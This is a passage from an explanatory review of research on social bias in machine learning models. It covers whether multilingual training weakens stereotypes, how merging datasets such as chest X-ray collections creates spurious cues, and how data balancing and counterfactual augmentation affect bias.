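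A lower score for Nie and colleagues' multilingual model could reflect less English training data, whatever effect the other four languages had. The model was trained on only about 10 billion English tokens, compared with 52 billion for the English model. OLMo 2's CrowS-Pairs score was still rising between 21 and 84 billion tokens, which makes this explanation plausible.

For *How Different Is Stereotypical Bias Across Languages?*, Öztürk, Nedelchev and colleagues (2023) translated StereoSet into German, French, Spanish and Turkish, and tested stereotyping and language skill in single-language and multilingual versions of BERT, GPT-2 and T5. In 11 of 14 comparisons, the multilingual version had a stereotype score closer to 50, the unbiased score. In 10 of the 14, it was worse at telling sensible options from nonsensical ones.

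BERT's results fit the explanation that a model needs language skill to show stereotypes. The multilingual version was worse at English, German and Turkish than the single-language versions, and its stereotype scores in those languages were closer to 50. It was much better at French and Spanish, and its stereotype scores there were further from 50. In Spanish, for example, the multilingual version had a language score of 68 and a stereotype score of 54.8, compared with 59 and 52.7 for the Spanish-only version.

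T5 is a partial exception. In German and French, its multilingual version had slightly better language scores and weaker stereotypes, so weaker language skills can't explain every reduction in stereotypes. But these were existing models with different training data, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the extra languages caused the change.

*EuroGEST* (2025) tested 24 multilingual models for gender stereotypes in 30 languages and found that larger models had stronger ones. Larger models usually know each language better, so this result also fits the idea that stereotypes get stronger as models get better at a language.

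### American stereotypes in translation

Öztürk and colleagues found the strongest stereotypes in the single-language English models, which scored from 57.0 to 60.2. The Turkish models scored 51.4 and 52.5. The researchers suspect the Turkish scores are lower partly because Americans wrote the test, StereoSet. Turkish text may contain many stereotypes that StereoSet doesn't cover.

*Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025) reviewed 106 articles and found that this problem was common. For example, English tests leave out caste, which matters greatly in India, and include stereotypes that don't exist elsewhere. A French version of CrowS-Pairs leaves out items that linked gay people with the colour pink, because French readers wouldn't recognise the stereotype.

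Grammar can also make a translated test unreliable. Finnish has one word, "hän", for both "he" and "she", so "He was timid" and "She was timid" become the same sentence. In French, a literal translation of "Women talk a lot" uses the adjective "bavardes", which becomes "bavards" when the subject changes to men. The two sentences then differ in more than the group they mention, so comparing their probabilities no longer isolates the stereotype.

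These problems limit what Nie and colleagues' result can show. Their speakers checked whether the translations preserved the American stereotypes, not whether the test covered German or Italian ones. A German model might have learned many German stereotypes that the test misses, and the multilingual model might have learned fewer or more of them.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning on several languages

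Levy, John and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages*, found no consistent reduction in bias. They used BERT models that judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, and tested them in English, Spanish, Chinese, Italian and Hebrew. Human translators prepared sentences that differed only in the group they mentioned, such as "This summit is a wonderful event to celebrate Jewish women". For each sentence pattern, the researchers calculated how much the predicted chance of positive sentiment varied between groups:

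bias = average over sentence patterns of the standard deviation between groups

If a model gives the summit sentence a 90% chance of being positive for one religion, 80% for another and 70% for a third, the standard deviation is about 8 percentage points, compared with zero for an unbiased model.

For the pretraining comparison, the researchers trained models on Wikipedia in one language or all five, with the same number of articles per language. They then fine-tuned each model to judge sentiment in a single language. For the fine-tuning comparison, they fine-tuned an existing multilingual BERT to judge sentiment, using examples in one language or all five. The table gives the bias in percentage points, averaged over sentences about women and men. In each cell, the first number is for one language and the second is for five.

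| | Pretraining: race | Pretraining: religion | Pretraining: nationality | Fine-tuning: race | Fine-tuning: religion | Fine-tuning: nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.4 → 6.1 | 10.8 → 9.5 | 1.6 → 1.6 | 5.2 → 4.2 | 6.1 → 8.7 | 3.7 → 5.3 |
| Spanish | 9.1 → 6.2 | 7.5 → 7.6 | 2.7 → 2.5 | 7.0 → 9.8 | 5.5 → 6.4 | 7.6 → 12.2 |
| Chinese | 5.1 → 3.1 | 6.2 → 12.2 | 3.7 → 2.4 | 8.7 → 10.3 | 5.4 → 10.3 | 4.2 → 8.6 |
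| Italian | 11.1 → 13.9 | 9.3 → 10.0 | 2.6 → 5.7 | 9.3 → 7.3 | 9.0 → 10.0 | 6.2 → 10.5 |
| Hebrew | 7.4 → 9.2 | 17.0 → 13.1 | 7.2 → 8.7 | 10.0 → 14.9 | 16.4 → 23.2 | 8.3 → 17.8 |

After multilingual pretraining, bias fell in seven cases, rose in seven and stayed the same in one. If the model pooled its languages, one would expect both rises and falls, but the languages' scores should also move closer together. The range of scores narrowed for religion, from 6.2–17.0 to 7.6–13.1, but widened for race and nationality.

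Lower bias scores could again reflect weaker skill. The researchers trained one multilingual model on all the articles and another on a sample no larger than a single language's share. The smaller model was less accurate than the single-language models in 19 of 20 comparisons. In Chinese sentences about nationality, for example, accuracy fell from 60% to 54%, close to guessing. The researchers do not specify which multilingual model produced the bias scores, so the amount of data may also have affected those scores.

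Multilingual fine-tuning increased bias in 13 of the 15 cases, all except race in English and Italian. However, the type of text also differed between languages. The English, Spanish and Chinese examples were Amazon reviews, the Italian ones were tweets and hotel reviews, and the Hebrew ones were comments on politicians' Facebook pages. When Levy and colleagues used only Amazon reviews in three languages, the differences in predicted sentiment shrank. Some of the increase may therefore come from mixing reviews with political comments rather than from mixing languages.

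### Do languages share stereotypes inside a model?

Some biases appear in all of a model's languages, while others depend on the language of the input. In the existing multilingual models that Levy and colleagues tested, sentences about Black people received more negative predictions than average in all five languages. But the models also tended to favour the nationalities and majority religion associated with each language. For instance, they rated Israelis more positively than average in Hebrew, and Italians in Italian.

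*Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (2023) found that several multilingual models had similar gender stereotypes in English and in Slavic languages, with an average correlation of 0.82. This could be because stereotypes cross between languages inside the model, or because speakers of these languages already share them. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) cites more direct evidence from Cao and colleagues (2024), who found that stereotypes from one language can influence a model's answers in another.

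More distant languages may share fewer stereotypes. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the same models produced stereotypes at different rates in English and Swahili. The differences were largest on culturally specific subjects and smallest on subjects that people discuss everywhere.

In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) looked for the neurons in three models that produce stereotyped answers in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. They gave the models incomplete sentences. For "___ are always too sensitive about things", for example, they measured the gap between the probabilities of "women" and "men". They then raised each neuron's activity from zero to its usual level in small steps and added up its effect on the gap. For each language, they selected the 500 neurons with the largest effects.

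Each pair of languages shared between 6.6% and 30.6% of these neurons. That is far more than chance would produce, since each model has hundreds of thousands of neurons and two random sets of 500 would share fewer than one on average. English and Chinese shared the most, and pairs that included Filipino shared relatively few. The researchers suggest that models store stereotypes more similarly in languages with plenty of training text. However, their Filipino test covered only gender and sexuality, which may explain some of the difference.

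Switching off the neurons linked to stereotypes lowered the BBQ bias score by 85% in Llama 3.1, 26% in OLMo 3 and 22% in Gemma 3. Llama also had the largest drop in general knowledge, with accuracy falling from 53% to 43%. At least some of these neurons seem to do more than store stereotypes, so switching them off may reduce a model's skill as well as its bias.

Even a shared component can have different effects in different languages. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) split a model's internal vectors into many features. They then removed one feature at a time and measured how stereotyped the model was in English, Spanish and Dutch. Only 6 to 18% of the features had a consistent effect across the three languages. Most effects were small, though, and random variation can easily make a small effect look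 inconsistent.

The same model can answer a question differently in different languages. In one example, a grandfather and grandson try to book a taxi by phone, and the question is which of them found the phone difficult. When the story gave no clue, Llama 3.1 chose the grandfather in English, Spanish and Dutch but correctly declined to choose in Turkish. When the story said that the grandson was struggling, the model still chose the grandfather in Dutch.

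These studies suggest that the stereotypes in a model are partly shared across languages and partly specific to each one. Adding a language to the training data could therefore weaken a stereotype in the other languages, strengthen it or leave it unchanged.

### More languages without more writers

The number of languages in training data can be a poor measure of its breadth. In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) tested three multilingual CLIP-style models in ten languages and concluded that adding languages had increased gender bias. They also report that one model, NLLB-CLIP, carried English gender stereotypes into languages without grammatical gender, such as Turkish and Finnish.

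The size of these effects is uncertain because the paper's text and tables conflict. For example, NLLB-CLIP's score of 2.58 is labeled as a link between gender and crime in the text, but as a link between race and crime in one of the tables.

The models' training may explain the transfer. All three started from existing image models and learned their additional languages from translated captions. NLLB-CLIP's developer, for instance, machine-translated the captions of 106,000 pictures into 201 languages. A Finnish translation of an American's caption still describes the same picture as the American did. Captions that Finns wrote for their own pictures might have a different effect. In the experiment with 100 billion captioned images, giving rare languages a larger share of the original web data slightly weakened the models' preference for "male".

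### What would reconcile the results?

The findings of Nie and colleagues conflict less with those of Levy and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Nie and colleagues studied only pretraining, while most of the increases in bias that Levy and colleagues found came from fine-tuning. They also used different tests, and a model could become less likely to prefer a stereotyped sentence while its judgements of positive and negative sentences vary more between groups.

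The main unanswered question is whether text in other languages itself weakens a stereotype or only displaces text that teaches it. Answering it would require a third kind of model, trained only on one language's share of the multilingual corpus. For German, this would mean comparing a model trained on 52 billion tokens of German with one trained on 10 billion tokens of German and one trained on 10 billion tokens each of German and four other languages.

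If the multilingual model showed the same stereotypes in German as the model trained on 10 billion tokens, the smaller amount of German would explain the reduction. If its stereotypes were weaker, the other languages would be reducing them, and if they were stronger, the other languages would be adding more. The models would also need to be similarly good at reading German. German speakers would have to write the test so that it covered stereotypes found in German text as well as those that Americans recognise.

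## Do balancing the data or adding new sources reduce bias?

Developers can deliberately change training data by adding a source that differs from the rest, discarding examples until groups are evenly matched, or writing new examples that contradict a stereotype. All three methods change the correlation between a group and a trait. Adding a source can also create a correlation that none of the original sources contained.

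### How merging sources creates a false cue

Suppose 800 of the 1,000 patients X-rayed at hospital A are ill, compared with 200 of the 1,000 at hospital B. Within one hospital's data, recognising the hospital doesn't help a model predict who is ill, because it is the same for every patient. In the merged data, a model that only recognises the hospital can answer "ill" for everyone at A and "healthy" for everyone at B, and be right for 1,600 of the 2,000 patients (80%) without using any sign of disease. But it misses every ill patient at B and gives a false alarm for every healthy patient at A. Researchers call this kind of link between hospital and illness a spurious correlation.

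*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports that pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York but only 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking patients in the merged data by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the chance that a random patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random patient without it, and guessing gives 0.5.

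An image network trained on pictures from both Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on the merged test pictures, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's and 0.733 on the NIH's when researchers tested them separately. Much of its apparent skill therefore came from telling the hospitals apart. This was easy to do, since another network identified the right hospital for more than 99.9% of pictures from these two sources. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient, but the hospital was also identifiable from most other parts of the picture.

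To isolate the effect, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each source and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both sources had a 5% rate, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from the same sources and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new patients from the same sources but 0.641 on the Indiana patients. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the pictures there showed pneumonia.

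The false cue doesn't necessarily make merging harmful. In Indiana, the network trained on the full merged collections scored 0.815, compared with 0.756 and 0.725 for the two networks each trained on a single source, though these differences could be due to chance.

A false cue can be as simple as the patient's age. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis of COVID-19* (2021) points out that most published COVID-19 detectors took their comparison images from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five, so a network could do well by telling children from adults. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays Classification* (2021) removed the large age differences and cropped the images to the lungs, but its networks still learned cues specific to each source.

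Merging datasets could create false cues about social groups too. Suppose a developer combines studio recordings of Londoners with recordings of Glaswegians calling a complaints line. A model trained on them to judge speakers' moods might learn to associate Glaswegian accents with anger. Testing it on more recordings from the same two sources wouldn't reveal the mistake. *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how well a model distinguishes between examples within a single source.

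### Adding a second hospital

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how often adding a data source does harm. They used four public collections of chest X-rays, each with 100,000 to 243,000 images, and nine labels, such as pneumonia. For each label, they trained one network on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second one. Repeating this for every label and every choice of first and second collection gave 108 settings.

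They tested both networks on four groups of patients, the ill and the healthy from each hospital, and measured each network by its accuracy on the group where it did worst. The model in the earlier example, which only recognises the hospital, would score zero on this measure despite being right 80% of the time overall.

Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 settings, or 43%, even though it made the training data more like the test data. When the researchers kept the total number of pictures constant, adding the hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 51% of settings. Extra pictures therefore explain some of the benefit of adding a hospital.

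In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for patients whom the hospital cue classifies correctly and fell for the others. This is good evidence that the networks used the cue. The harm also tended to be worse when the disease was much rarer in the added collection than in the original.

Adding data from another hospital nearly always helped networks detect an enlarged heart, but often made them worse at detecting pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that networks rely less on signs of which hospital an image came from when detecting an enlarged heart, because it is easier to recognise. This fits Hall and colleagues' finding that networks amplify a bias more when the group is easier to recognise than what they are trained to detect.

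### When another source helps

In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) used records from 12 American hospitals to train models to predict which intensive care patients would die. They used 1,500 patients from each hospital for training and 400 for testing. Adding one hospital's records raised the AUC at a second hospital by 0.08 but lowered it at a third by 0.01.

To choose sources in advance, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart. The lower the classifier's confidence, the more similar they considered the hospitals. This measure correlated weakly but significantly with how well a model trained at one hospital worked at the other. Differences in patients' age, race and sex did not significantly predict how well the model worked at the other hospital.

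At one hospital, a model trained only on local records had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Adding a mixture from all the hospitals did not change it, so the broadest addition was not the most useful one for this hospital. A more flexible type of model was less sensitive to which hospitals were added, and at another hospital it improved slightly even with data from the three least similar ones.

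Better overall performance did not always come with smaller gaps between patient groups. At the hospital where similar sources raised the AUC to 0.855, the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups grew from 20 to 45 percentage points. At another hospital, the same strategy cut the gap from 33 points to 5. With only 400 test patients per hospital, some groups were probably tiny, so these changes may be mostly due to chance.

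A developer often can't tell which source will suit new users. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) trained networks to detect glaucoma and tested them on a dataset not used in training. Training on two sources gave an AUC 0.048 lower than training on the better one alone. But identifying the better source required diagnoses from the new dataset, so combining the two still offered some protection against choosing the worse one.

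Changing the model's design can make it safer to merge datasets. *HarMoE* (2026) increased a chest X-ray model's pretraining data from 377,000 to 873,000 images by adding more collections. Its design separates the disease features that the collections share from the biases specific to each one. The model did better on several tests, including some on images from outside the training collections.

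### Removing examples to balance the data

Balancing is meant to remove a correlation by changing how many examples of each kind the model is trained on. In the two-hospital example, a developer could discard 750 of the 800 healthy patients at hospital B. That leaves 200 ill patients and 50 healthy ones, so 80% of patients are ill at both hospitals and recognising the hospital no longer helps the model predict illness. However, the developer loses more than a third of the merged data.

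Compton and colleagues balanced their X-ray collections in this way. In 45 of the 47 settings where merging had done harm, balancing gave better worst-group accuracy than merging without it. But training on the balanced pair beat training on a single hospital's data in only 33 of those. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 settings where merging had already helped, probably because it discarded useful images. Balancing did harm less often when the researchers kept the number of images constant.

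Choosing which examples to keep also affects bias. *Beyond Pooling* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, selecting matched examples from different sites can remove between-site differences that random selection leaves in place.

### What leaks through balanced labels

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018), Wang, Zhao and colleagues took COCO and imSitu, the two photograph collections from the earlier study of who cooks, and discarded pictures until each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and women. They then trained networks to name the objects or activities, but not anyone's gender.

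To look for remaining bias, they trained a second network to predict the gender of the person in a picture from the correct labels alone, and a third to predict it from the first network's output scores. Both used data with equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The last column gives the first network's mean average precision, which measures how well it recognised objects or activities, out of 100.

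| Training data | Pictures | Gender guessed from correct labels | Gender guessed from network's outputs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.2 |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 53.2% | 63.2% | 48.2 |
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 68.3% | 76.9% | 41.0 |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 54.0% | 74.8% | 34.6 |

After balancing, the correct labels revealed almost nothing about gender, but the networks' outputs still revealed a lot. The researchers defined amplification as the difference in accuracy between the two guessers, after adding random errors to the correct labels to make them as inaccurate as the network. On this measure, balancing barely changed amplification, which went from 9.9 to 10.4 points in COCO and from 20.5 to 21.6 in imSitu.

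Wang and colleagues suggest that the networks relied on unlabelled details in the pictures. Even if equal numbers of men and women are cooking, children may appear more often in the women's pictures. A network that learns to associate children with cooking will then tend to predict cooking in other pictures of women.

The comparison may overstate the amplification because the network's outputs were detailed scores, while the correct labels were yes or no. Detailed scores can reveal gender even if they don't change the network's final answers. But this wouldn't explain why balancing the labels made so little difference.

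Changing the training method worked better than balancing the data. The researchers trained a critic to guess gender from the network's internal representation, and trained the network to make the critic fail. With the original data, this cut bias amplification from 9.9 to 4.6 points in COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 points in imSitu, and it reduced accuracy much less than balancing did.

In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) examined the effect of a second cue. They trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was small or large, using pictures in which the colour of a strip of red or blue noise usually predicted the answer. They then tested the networks on pictures in which colour did not predict the answer. Balancing the colours in training raised worst-group accuracy from 38% to 84%. When a green cross in one corner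 also correlated with the answer, balancing only the colours gave a worst-group accuracy of 56%.

In another version, the colour depended on both the answer and the factor the researchers balanced. Worst-group accuracy was then zero, because the network couldn't separate the two influences. So balancing can work well against a single, separate cue, but developers of real datasets rarely know they have found every cue. Subramonian and colleagues' theory showed that equal numbers don't guarantee equal errors even without a misleading cue.

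### Balancing a billion captioned pictures

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, tried balancing at a much larger scale. They trained over 150 CLIP-style models, each on a billion image-text pairs from the web. Their method gives every pair a weight, q, between 0 and 1, and uses it to decide which pairs to keep. In simplified form, the weights must satisfy the following equation for each occupation:

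sum over pairs of q × (s − ½) × y = 0

Here, s is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and y is 1 if the pair concerns that occupation and 0 otherwise. If 70 of 100 nurses are women, giving the women's pairs a weight of 3/7 and the men's a weight of 1 leaves about 30 of each. A similar equation equalises the total numbers of women and men. In practice, the researchers had to discard only about 10% of all pairs.

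Balancing the data reduced both of the biases measured. One was a preference for the label "man" or the label "woman" on random pictures, as in the experiment with 100 billion captioned images. The other was an association between gender and occupation. Balancing did not significantly affect the models' ability to recognise men and women.

The researchers also tried to deal with indirect cues. A model might link pilots with men because cockpits resemble machines, and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. So they removed the correlations between gender and a list of related words, such as "computer" and "briefcase". This further reduced the general preference for one gender but weakened the effect on occupational associations, probably because no set of weights could satisfy all the requirements at once.

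Timing also affected the two biases differently. The general preference depended mostly on the data the model saw last, even if that was only the final 10% of training. The association with occupations depended on how much of the training used balanced data, whether that data came first or last. A short round of balanced fine-tuning may therefore correct the first bias but leave much of the second.

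Balancing the data made models better at classifying objects but worse at matching pictures with captions. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues traced this to the removal of pictures of people, who are rare in object tests but common in caption tests.

Balancing no longer hurt performance in a later comparison that used a newer training method, a filter for well-matched captions and 10 billion examples. It raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.5% and also improved caption matching. The researchers measured association bias by showing the model pictures of a man and a woman and having it choose which one had a given occupation. For the most skewed occupation, balancing reduced the gap between how often the model chose each gender from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on one set of faces, from 38.2 to 33.7 on another, and from 28.4 to 20.5 on more natural photographs. At least 70% of the measured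 bias remained in each case.

### Writing examples that break the pattern

A developer can add counterfactual examples, which are copies of existing examples with the group changed, instead of discarding examples that fit a stereotype. Software adds "He works as a nurse" for each "She works as a nurse", and vice versa. A corpus with 70 sentences about female nurses and 30 about male nurses then has 100 of each.

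Testing this properly means training a language model from scratch, which is expensive. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, used small models that learn from about 100 million words, including children's books, subtitles and speech addressed to children. Each training run took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT. They measured bias by averaging the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores.

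Adding gender-swapped sentences made the corpus 59% larger and clearly reduced the models' bias. To test whether the extra text caused this, the researchers trained another model on a corpus with the same number of randomly duplicated sentences instead. Its language performance dropped about as much as with the swaps, but its bias fell only slightly, so the swaps themselves reduced bias. Repeating the experiment with four random seeds gave similar results.

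The researchers also used a language model to rewrite the corpus, randomly changing references to race and gender. This reduced bias more than the simple gender swaps did. It slightly improved language skills too, so weaker skills can't explain the reduction. They suggest the greater variety of words and sentence structures helped, and cite a 2022 study that found a similar pattern in RoBERTa, a larger model.

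Trhlik and colleagues also removed the 3.4% of sentences that classifiers had flagged as toxic or hateful. Bias fell significantly, whereas removing the same number of other sentences had a smaller effect. When a large language model rewrote the toxic sentences politely instead, bias fell surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriting introduced that model's own biases. Deleting toxic text also has risks. For example, the word list used to filter the C4 web corpus disproportionately removed pages in African American English.

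These results come from English tests of small models. Gender-swapped copies also closely resemble the sentence pairs in CrowS-Pairs, so a model could improve on this test without treating people more fairly in longer conversations. The method is less proven for pictures, since adding edited photographs had mixed effects in Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment.

Counterfactual captions can also correct an existing model. In *SANER*, Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewrote captions such as "A woman is eating salad" with "man" and "person". They then trained a small extra layer for a CLIP-style model to place the "person" version equally close to the "woman" and "man" versions. When the model searched a collection of faces for people in various occupations, its gender skew score fell from 33.7 to 14.5. For an occupation with exactly those scores, the more common gender's share of the results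 would fall from about 70% to 58%. The training largely preserved how the model represents captions that state a gender, so a search for "a female doctor" could still return women.

### What happens to the correlation

To compare the three approaches, suppose a corpus has 100 sentences about people cooking, 70 about women and 30 about men. Children appear in 60% of the sentences about women and 20% of those about men. A developer could add a source with 50 sentences about women cooking and 50 about men cooking, discard 40 of the original sentences about women at random, or add a gender-swapped copy of every sentence. The table assumes that children appear at the same rates in the new source.

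| Change | Sentences | Women among all cooks | Women among cooks with children |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 70% | 88% |
| Add the new source | 200 | 60% | 82% |
| Balance by discarding | 60 | 50% | 75% |
| Add swapped copies | 200 | 50% | 50% |

The new source dilutes the link between women and cooking, but a source in which 80% of cooks were women would have strengthened it. Balancing removes that link but leaves the indirect link through children, and Wang and colleagues suspected something similar in their photographs. Swapping removes both links because each copy changes only the gender in the sentence. However, swapping works only if the software recognises every word that reveals gender, and it can produce nonsense, such as a man giving birth.

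None of these changes corrects a biased label. Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* (2024) describes models that choose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, which are lower for Black patients than for equally sick white patients. Balancing or copying such records would still train a model to predict costs instead of medical need.

New sources have an advantage over the other methods in reducing performance disparities because they can supply examples that the existing data lacks. Neither swapping "London" for "Glasgow" in a transcript nor discarding London recordings teaches a speech recogniser what Glaswegians sound like. It needs recordings of Glaswegians, preferably made in the same conditions as those of Londoners. Viewpoint bias raises a similar problem. If software replaces "young city-dweller" with "retired villager" in an essay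 about banning cars, the essay still expresses the city-dweller's opinions.
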